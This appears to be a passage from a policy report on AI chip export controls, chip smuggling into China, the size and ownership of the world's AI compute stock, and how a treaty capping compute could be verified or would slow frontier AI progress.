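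Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home.

Since November 19, 2026, anyone who exports advanced AI chips has needed a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another restricted country. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million. At about 16,000 for each H100, that is

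12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

Running at half speed, 750 H100s would take about fifteen days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, but more than twenty years to repeat Grok 4's training run. Under this threshold, a Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips at a single site for experiments and mid-sized models, but not for a frontier run. The threshold is also far above the sixteen H100-equivalents at which Scher and colleagues would begin to regulate clusters.

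The rule counts chips together when their data centres operate as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a large cluster between two connected buildings. It also applies when the owner of chips already abroad starts supplying Chinese customers. Data centres that were already supplying them when the rule was published have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security.

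The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies may still ship to their own data centres there if they report the shipments.

Enforcement depends on data-centre operators finding out who their customers are and who owns those customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot enforce even its existing policies without this kind of identity check. A company could also rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. That would help with experiments and with running models, but it would work poorly for training a large model, because chips at different operators could not exchange data fast enough.

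### Three bills in Congress

Congress may soon write much of this policy into law. The annual defence bill contains three measures on chips.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would give Congress a say over exports of advanced chips. BIS already refuses such sales, so the ban would mainly stop the president from relaxing the policy.

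The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way of reporting their location. Exporters would have to notify the government if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with their chips. A House committee approved a similar bill by 42 votes to none in March. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, argues that even the impression of US government control over chips would make foreign customers trust the chips less.

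Under the MATCH Act, as Roll Call describes it, the US government would work with allied suppliers to keep chipmaking equipment from manufacturers in adversary countries. If an ally did not adopt the controls, the United States would apply its own licensing rules to that ally's companies. The Dutch government has objected on ASML's behalf. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that the version in the defence bill is softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy. The official said the legislation would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access.

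House leaders released the final text on December 8, 2026, and the House could vote within days. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had already approved the three measures, and Congress was on track to pass them, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). They were not yet law on December 9. A year earlier, Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from the defence bill.

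### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

The best estimate is about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but the true figure could easily be half or twice that. Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun after the rules tightened in October 2023. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Congress in *Written Testimony* that there was no public evidence of it before then, but that industry sources described large H100 operations by early 2024. Journalists at The Information later interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which showed evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

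Researchers have tried to measure the trade in restricted chips by looking at sellers in China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among listings that gave a quantity, those for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for single cards about 400. The total implied that sellers had about 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024. However, CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

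Outside China, researchers can add up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing. Epoch AI counted about 282,000 H100-equivalents in such allegations and then adjusted for cases that were false or that nobody had discovered. A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Suppose half of the alleged chips really reached China:

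- if a quarter of smuggling comes to light, 282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 560,000
- if a tenth comes to light, 282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 1.4 million
- if four-fifths comes to light, 282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 180,000

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 using this method and 700,000 using a second method based on the number of Chinese sellers and their likely sales. The table gives its combined estimate in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets. The first row combines CNAS's figure for 2024 with a later projection for 2025 by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk. The totals are medians of separate simulations, so they do not equal the sum of the two years' figures.

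| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS and ChinaTalk | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The agreement between the rows is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's estimate and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for the Chinese side of the trade.

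Customs records offer a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap of about $3 billion, but differences in how customs offices classify goods may also contribute.

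*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, reports a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. Sastry and colleagues put the power draw of 20,000 H100s at 25 megawatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million H100s. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the computing power would be greater still. The SemiAnalysis figure dates from December 2026 and may include a further year of smuggling.

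### The Megaspeed affair

Two cases account for almost 90% of the chips in Epoch AI's list of allegations, and no court has yet ruled on most of the claims. In one case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company that sent most of them to China. The indictment specifies that servers worth $510 million arrived there.

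The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, by November 2025. When Nvidia listed the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000, which left about 50,000 unaccounted for. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes the company's ownership as opaque and possibly linked to China.

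A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert American AI technology to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The case became a political scandal in late 2026 after revelations that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information. According to Shepardson and Freifeld, the three chip measures gained momentum as lawmakers looked into the matter.

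Export officials had no list of where Megaspeed's chips were supposed to be. The discrepancy appeared only when someone compared the import records with an on-site count, a comparison that a chip registry would make routine.

### Less computing power, at a higher price

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

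Nvidia told investors in 2023 that China had historically provided 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept that share, it would have about twice the computing power it has now. But its share would probably have fallen even without the export controls, because American companies have since increased their spending enormously and Chinese developers have less money to spend. The six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

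Prices are better evidence that the controls have hurt Chinese companies, which would hardly have paid so much for computing power if they had had good alternatives. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the 2025 ban, equivalent to only about 220,000 H100s. That is about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with roughly $31,000 for an H100 at 2025 prices. This comparison overstates the extra cost, because the H20's fast memory makes it more useful than its arithmetic speed suggests. Smuggled servers could also cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

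Without smuggling, China would have had about a third less computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the export controls' future effect therefore depends on enforcement.

### A lag of months

Chinese models have stayed closer to the frontier than one would expect from China's share of AI chips. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that they had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

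A rough calculation gives an idea of what to expect from chips alone. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year. If ability depended only on training compute, and developers in both countries used the same share of their chips for training, a sevenfold disadvantage would amount to a lag of

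log 7 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.2 years,

or a little over fourteen months. The observed average is half that. Chinese developers must have made up the difference in other ways, such as more efficient methods, rented chips, or learning from the published work and the outputs of American models.

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of a strong model trained on restricted hardware. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s for about two months in 2024, at a rental cost of less than $6 million for the final run. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule and could legally sell it to China until October 2023. At the precision DeepSeek used, the H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100, and only its connections to other chips were slower. V3 is therefore strong evidence that the 2022 limits were too loose. Critics of the controls took it as proof that clever engineering could make up for missing chips,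 but it is weaker evidence about what DeepSeek could have done with much slower chips.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a more recent case. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that K3 approached the performance of leading American systems although Moonshot had comparatively little computing power. A week after the release, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science policy, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300s, which belong to the banned Blackwell line, and of using others in Thailand. He also alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 partly on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model, a technique known as distillation. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

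If the allegations are true, K3 is a product of leaky controls rather than a demonstration that a company can do without the best chips. Not all of the alleged conduct was clearly illegal. A Chinese company needed a licence to acquire such servers anywhere, but until November it could generally rent time on someone else's. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS now makes contestable claims about whether some earlier rental arrangements were lawful.

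The remote-access rule may provide a clearer test. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026, but one source said the new restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later.

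These are forecasts by people close to the companies, made within days of the rule taking effect. The same source attributed GLM-5.5's delay not only to a lack of chips but also to American companies' better safeguards against distillation. Z.AI still released a smaller model that month, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times the size. If Moonshot's forecast is right, losing rented chips would halve the pace of its major releases. That would be a serious setback for a company trying to catch up, but it would not keep Moonshot below any fixed level of ability.

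### Limits on one country and limits on everyone

The controls are meant to keep China behind the United States. A treaty would need to limit how many chips the world makes, which the controls do not do, so nothing since 2022 has tested the effect of a cap on production. A chip that Nvidia is barred from selling to Moonshot goes to another customer. After the November rule, data centres in Asia began looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times.

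Smuggling would also matter more under a treaty. By the end of 2025, an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, had been smuggled into China. The United States could tolerate that and keep a large lead. Under a ban on training runs the size of Grok 4's, it would be a disaster. In one cluster at half speed, those chips could repeat that run in about nine days. They are probably scattered among many owners, which would make such a run much harder, but a government determined to break a treaty could try to gather them.

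Smuggling has been easier than it would be under a treaty that China had joined. Selling restricted chips is not a crime in China, so dealers could advertise them online, and BIS had no inspectors in Chinese data centres. But a treaty's inspectors would have to look for cheating by governments as well as by criminals. Allen's testimony describes smugglers who faked serial numbers to deceive people checking their servers, and a state could do that more thoroughly.

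Enforcement has also been slow. BIS left remote access to the chips open for four years after it restricted their sale, and the indictment came long after BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company. Such delays are tolerable when the aim is to raise a rival's costs, but not under a treaty with a breakout time of two months.

American policy has been unstable as well. One administration never enforced its predecessor's main rule. It also banned the H20, allowed it again and then licensed a much faster chip. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Rhodium Group sees the United States choosing between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects something in between. A treaty could make such changes harder, because a government that went back to selling chips freely would be breaking an international promise.

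## What could be done about the chips that already exist?

If a treaty were signed at the end of 2026, roughly 50 million H100-equivalents would already have been sold, with no registry showing where they are. Governments could find most of them by asking a few large companies. The rest would be much harder to find because they could be at sites too small to recognise from outside. If the limit on training runs were as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, such a site could still carry out a forbidden run.

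### The size of the stock

In the latest full count, Epoch AI estimated that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were running. The estimate of running chips assumes that a chip takes three months to go from sale to use. If that is right, about a fifth of the world's AI computing power was in transit, in warehouses or in unfinished server rooms, and inspectors who visited only working data centres would have missed it.

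The stock has grown a great deal since then. Figures from Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, put sales in the last quarter of 2025 at about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Quarterly sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, or about 26 per cent a quarter. At that rate, sales in 2026 would be

4.5 × (1.26 + 1.26² + 1.26³ + 1.26⁴) ≈ 33 million,

which would bring the total to about 53 million.

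Two other figures fit this estimate. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Nvidia had about two-thirds of the market at the end of 2025, and at that share all designers together would make about 35 million. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is twice Google's figure for the last quarter of 2025, about what 2.5-fold yearly growth would produce in three quarters.

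The 50 million figure is rough. Most of Epoch AI's estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. They also cover only the largest chip designers and include retired chips.

Some papers also confuse chips with H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten write of 20.2 million "chips", but the figure they use measures H100-equivalents. The error made little difference for 2025, because Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the number of actual chips at roughly 20 million too. It would matter more now, because Nvidia is expected to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, each equivalent to nearly four H100s.

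### Owners and buildings

Ownership of AI chips is highly concentrated. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Together with other companies that researchers can name, they owned 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 78 per cent. Chinese companies, counted as a group, owned another 1.12 million, and smaller or unknown owners held the remaining 3.36 million.

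Those figures come from company accounts, analysts and press reports, and they cover legal sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of the Chinese total. Most smuggled chips are presumably counted in the 3.36 million, since the smugglers' front companies bought them outside China. If so, the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China would make up about a fifth of that category.

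Far fewer chips have a known location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold about 15 per cent of the stock, or 3 million H100-equivalents. Much of the gap between 78 and 15 per cent exists because Epoch AI looked only for large sites with public records, not because the locations are secret. Microsoft, for example, knows where its data centres are, and a government could require it to disclose their locations.

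An inspector who knows who owns the chips and where they are still doesn't know who is using them. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 but owned very few of them. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. Owners would have to declare their customers too, and one building might serve several of them.

Koopmanschap and Barten use the ownership figures to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. They expect that further work would trace most of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound. The bound applies to an unknown buyer but not to a government, which could order a well-known company to move its chips to a secret site. The figure is also a year old. If the same share of the stock were untraced at the end of 2026, the bound would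 be about 2.6 million.

### Could a treaty simply wait for old chips to wear out?

A treaty that covered only new chips would avoid the search altogether, but the old ones would keep working for years. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia data-centre chip at three to six years. Because sales have grown so fast, most of the stock is young. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year before the treaty and every chip lasts *L* years, the share of pre-treaty chips still working after *t* years is

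1 − 2.5^−(*L* − *t*).

| Years after the treaty begins | Still working if chips last three years | Still working if chips last six years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 99% |
| 2 | 60% | 97% |
| 3 | 0% | 94% |
| 4 | 0% | 84% |
| 5 | 0% | 60% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

Chips fail at different ages, so the actual decline would be smoother. The six-year column is probably closer to what would happen under a treaty, because owners often replace working chips when faster ones come out, and they would have less reason to do so if new chips were scarce. A cheater could also keep hidden chips switched off to use later.

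Leading developers move on to newer chips fairly quickly. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. But those developers were competing with each other and could all buy better chips. One per cent of a stock of 50 million chips, gathered in one cluster, could still repeat Grok 4's training run in about twelve days. A treaty that exempted existing chips would therefore leave forbidden training possible for at least three years, and probably for five or six.

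Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes into a monitored site, the search for hidden chips matters only at the start, because a secret cluster can't get replacements. The stock of chips that inspectors missed would then shrink as chips failed.

### What outsiders can see

Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes an AI data centre from other buildings in a satellite image. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so towers beside such a small building would look odd.

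An operator with 1,000 H100s can cool them with air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units. Aircraft and drones would take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures would show the same equipment, and a government can close its airspace to them.

How much this matters depends on how much training a small site could do. The table shows how long H100s running at half their 8-bit speed would take to reach the lowest and highest compute thresholds at which the proposed treaties would ban training.

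| H100s | Power | Can outsiders recognise the site? | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | yes, unless someone hides it well | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | mostly | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | with difficulty | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | hardly ever | 4 months | 320 years |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | hardly ever | 2 years | 2,000 years |

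Satellites would be a good safeguard for a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP but a poor one for a limit of 10²⁴. A site small enough to escape notice would need three years or more to reach 10²⁷, and someone might reveal it in that time. But a site a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably detect could exceed 10²⁴ in twelve days.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin, coming from a single open-source study in which Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognising data centres. The program found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed the only four below it, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more determined search might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about.

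The figure is also a limit on power rather than on computing. Leading chips have been getting about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site filled with chips two years newer than the H100 would have the computing power of about 20,000 H100s. The computing power that could escape notice therefore grows with each generation of chips.

Electricity records can narrow the search for existing chips. An AI data centre tends to draw steady power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses some corporate and Chinese sites. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power on that scale, but inspectors could still visit every candidate, since the IAEA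 carries out about 2,900 inspections a year. Visiting every candidate would be impractical at 0.1 megawatts, because the United States alone has millions of commercial customers with a similar load.

### Deliberate hiding

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. A government could run a data centre on its own generators, which would keep it out of the utility's records, or put it underground. It could also disconnect the cluster from the internet. This would hardly hinder a training run, because the heavy traffic stays inside the cluster.

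Sensors placed nearby might pick up the vibration of fans and compressors, even from an underground site. But inspectors would first need to know where to put them, and the operator could dampen the vibration. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be hard to hide. They stress that the subject has had little study.

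People may be a better source of information about hidden chips than sensors. A site with 100,000 chips needs builders, electricians, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might tell a foreign government or an inspector. Scher and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers and allowing challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site that the host government has not declared. This may work less well for a site with 100 chips, which might need only a few trusted staff.

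### Could intelligence agencies count a rival's chips to within 5 per cent?

An agency could also estimate a country's total stock and compare it with what the country declares. A large gap would show that chips were missing even if nobody knew where they were. The likely accuracy of such an estimate is disputed, and a 5 per cent margin of error is optimistic.

Researchers using public sources have already traced 78 per cent of the existing stock of chips to named owners. Intelligence agencies could add evidence from intercepted messages, informants and customs files. Nvidia and the other sellers also have exact records of who first bought their chips, which the American government could demand to see.

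The errors in public estimates are still well over 5 per cent, even for Nvidia, the best-documented company. Epoch AI's sales model estimated that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by October 2025, when Nvidia's chief executive put the figure at 4 million, a difference of about 8 per cent. For the newer Blackwell chips, the model estimated 2.5 million and he said 3 million, a difference of about 15 per cent. Nvidia's order books would remove these errors, but they would not show where the chips went after the first sale.

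For China, smuggling makes the uncertainty much larger. Epoch AI's range for smuggled computing power is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, while China's total at the end of 2025 was only about 2 million. Agencies may know more than Epoch AI does, but they would need to know far more to reduce this uncertainty substantially. Chinese-made chips add to the difficulty because an American agency can't ask Huawei for its sales records.

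Even a 5 per cent error would leave a lot of computing power unaccounted for. For China, it would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in two months or to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours. For the United States, which has about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power, it would have been about 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to repeat that run in a little over eight days. Both amounts would be larger now. Chinese analysts would therefore miss more computing power with the same percentage error, although their job would be easier in one respect because the largest American owners publish accounts.

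An estimate this accurate would be good enough for a treaty meant to stop either country from gaining a large lead in total computing power, but not for enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. It might still deter cheating, because a government thinking of hiding 50,000 chips would not know how accurate the other side's count was.

### Gathering chips in declared sites

Scher and colleagues would require every cluster of more than sixteen H100-equivalents to be in a declared site. None of the other seven proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would gather chips in this way.

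The rule would make violations much easier to prove. Without it, inspectors who found 500 chips in a warehouse would have to establish how the owner had used them. Under the rule, the owner would be in breach just for having them there. Police and customs officers could enforce it without knowing anything about AI training, and an honest owner would have a reason to come forward early.

The burden would fall mainly on universities, hospitals, smaller companies and government departments, because the five largest owners already run big data centres. Some would object to sending confidential data to a shared building. Armed forces would object most, and exempting them would leave a convenient place to hide a forbidden project.

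Gathering chips into a few well-connected sites makes secret cheating harder, because a thousand small clusters are hard to inspect, but it also makes open withdrawal from the treaty easier. A government would need time to collect scattered chips for a large training run. If the chips were already together, it could expel the inspectors and start at once. The tradeoff is reasonable if other governments would respond quickly to a withdrawal, but not if they would spend months arguing about it.

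### Checking what the chips are doing

Once chips are at a declared site, inspectors have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. Scher and colleagues would start by checking whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Most existing chips are not secure enough for self-reporting, so inspectors would at first have to rely on what they could see and measure around the chips.

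Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, who could check the wiring, watch for unapproved changes and make sure nobody removed any chips. Tamper-proof cameras could keep watch when the inspectors were away. But a server looks much the same from the outside whether it is running a model for customers or training one.

Inspectors could learn more by measuring power use and network traffic. When developers train a large model, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange updates to its weights. Chips that serve a finished model mostly need to communicate with the few others that share the same copy. Inspectors could put their own meters on the cables and look for the heavier traffic that training produces. Five of the proposals would also restrict the speed of the connections, so that small groups of chips could serve customers but could not easily train a model together.

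However, training is becoming harder to distinguish from serving customers. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Producing the attempts looks much like serving customers, so meters would probably detect older kinds of training more reliably than reinforcement learning.

Rerunning declared work is a more direct check. The operator keeps a record of the model, the inputs and the outputs, and inspectors repeat a random sample on hardware they trust. If the outputs match, and the declared work accounts for all of the chip's time, the chip had no time for anything else. By Shavit's sampling formula, an operator who misused a tenth of all chip-hours would face a 90 per cent chance of being caught if inspectors reran 22 chip-hours chosen at random. This assumes that a rerun always exposes a false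 record. But two chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, so inspectors would have to decide how much difference to accept. Customers may also object to inspectors rerunning their private conversations.

If none of these checks gives enough assurance, the operator can switch the chips off. Inspectors can easily confirm this, because switched-off servers draw almost no power and produce almost no heat. Everyone would lose the permitted uses of those chips, so Koopmanschap and Barten see better monitoring mainly as a way to avoid shutdowns and make a treaty more attractive.

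Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one place. That holds when a company cheats and its government wants to stop it, but a government that is itself cheating also controls the building and the power supply. Foreign inspectors could report that the chips were back on but could not turn them off. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

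## How much would a freeze or cap on production slow frontier AI?

If the world stopped making AI chips at the end of 2026, frontier developers could probably keep up their usual growth in computing power for most of a year by using chips already in production and chips that other companies use now. After that, progress would slow sharply if research on better algorithms depends on computing power. On that assumption, a five-year halt would allow roughly a year and a half's worth of progress at the pace of 2019 to 2025, compared with three to four years' worth without a halt.

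### How fast computing power is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That average includes 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and the H100 had been followed by quarterly sales growth of about sixfold a year. Since 2024, sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive.

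When sales grow at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. An annual growth factor of about 2.5 is therefore a better guide to the next few years than 3.3. During 2026, the total number of H100-equivalents sold rises by an estimated factor of 2.65, from 20 million to 53 million.

Growth in arithmetic speed understates growth in the work the chips can do. Jason Li found in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory speed and communication between chips, which have both been improving, and a halt would end those gains too.

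Frontier developers' computing power has been growing faster than the total. OpenAI's quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year, outpacing OpenAI’s 3x*. Each dollar also buys more computation every year. A limit on production would therefore have to interrupt growth of about fourfold a year at the leading companies.

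### Chips still on the way

The number of working chips would keep rising for months after a halt in production. Fabs make logic dies about sixteen weeks before the finished chips ship, and the chips then have to be installed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that installation takes between 1.5 and six months, with a middle estimate of three months. The cloud company CoreWeave reported about three months in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year.

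Suppose fabs stopped making AI logic dies on 31 December 2026 and packaging plants finished the dies they had. At the current growth rate, the stock would consist of roughly

- 42 million H100-equivalents already running
- 11 million sold but not yet running
- 18 million still in production.

The last of these would come into use about seven months after the halt, bringing the total to about 70 million. By then, the computing power in use would have risen by two-thirds. If the treaty stopped packaging instead, the total would level off two months sooner, at about 60 million.

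### Taking over other users' chips

Frontier developers could also grow by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. Taking over the rest would have given them a fourfold rise. At 3.3-fold growth a year, that is

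log 4 ÷ log 3.3 ≈ 1.16 years,

or about 14 months of growth.

This is too generous, because Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs would compete for the same chips. It also uses the world's growth rate, but the developers need fourfold growth to keep up their usual pace. The table uses Epoch AI's newer estimates, published in September. For 2026, it assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their computing power, which fits third-party forecasts of their data-centre capacity, and that the others grew 2.6-fold, like the rest of the world.

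| Millions of H100-equivalents in use | End of 2025 | End of 2026, projected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| All five | 6.1 | 20 |
| World | 16 | 42 |

At the end of 2025, the five developers could have increased their computing power 2.6-fold by taking over all the chips they didn't already have. That equals about eight months of growth at fourfold a year. By the end of 2026, the possible increase falls to 2.1-fold, or about six months of growth. The chips on the way would extend that time. If the five developers went from 20 million chips to all 70 million, they would have 3.5 times as much computing power, equal to about eleven months of growth.

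The figures for DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because neither Alphabet nor Meta discloses how it divides its chips between frontier AI and other work. DeepMind may have used between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

The five would be unlikely to get every chip. Google and Meta need many of theirs to choose advertisements and videos, cloud companies have contracts with other customers, and American developers probably could not take over the chips in China. If the five got half of what others use, they would have about seven months of growth. Some of this shift is already happening without a treaty. Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The hourly price of using an AI chip rose about 30 per cent between the start of 2026 and May.

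A developer can also move its own chips from customers to research. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between the two in 2025, so it could roughly double its research compute if it stopped serving customers. That would be worth another six months of growth, but it would end most of the company's income. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for model-generated text appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so developers would lose more and more income by turning customers away.

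A limit on production alone leaves this gap open for most of a year, but governments could close much of it by limiting how much computing power each developer may use.

### From compute to ability

How much a compute shortage would slow AI depends on how closely AI's abilities track compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this relationship. It measures ability by "time horizon", a metric from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

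The model has two equations. In the first, the task length *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of algorithms *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*).

If *A* doubles, a developer needs half as much compute for the same result. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*.

Here *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and *β* measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as algorithms get better.

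Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to *E*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*. For that rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so in the long run

growth of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth of *E*.

If training and experiments keep the same shares of a developer's compute, the two equations combine into

growth of *Y* = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of compute,

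where *γ* is the percentage by which task length rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *γ* at about 0.45 and take 0.95 for *λ*/*β* from earlier work on OpenAI. Task length then grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute.

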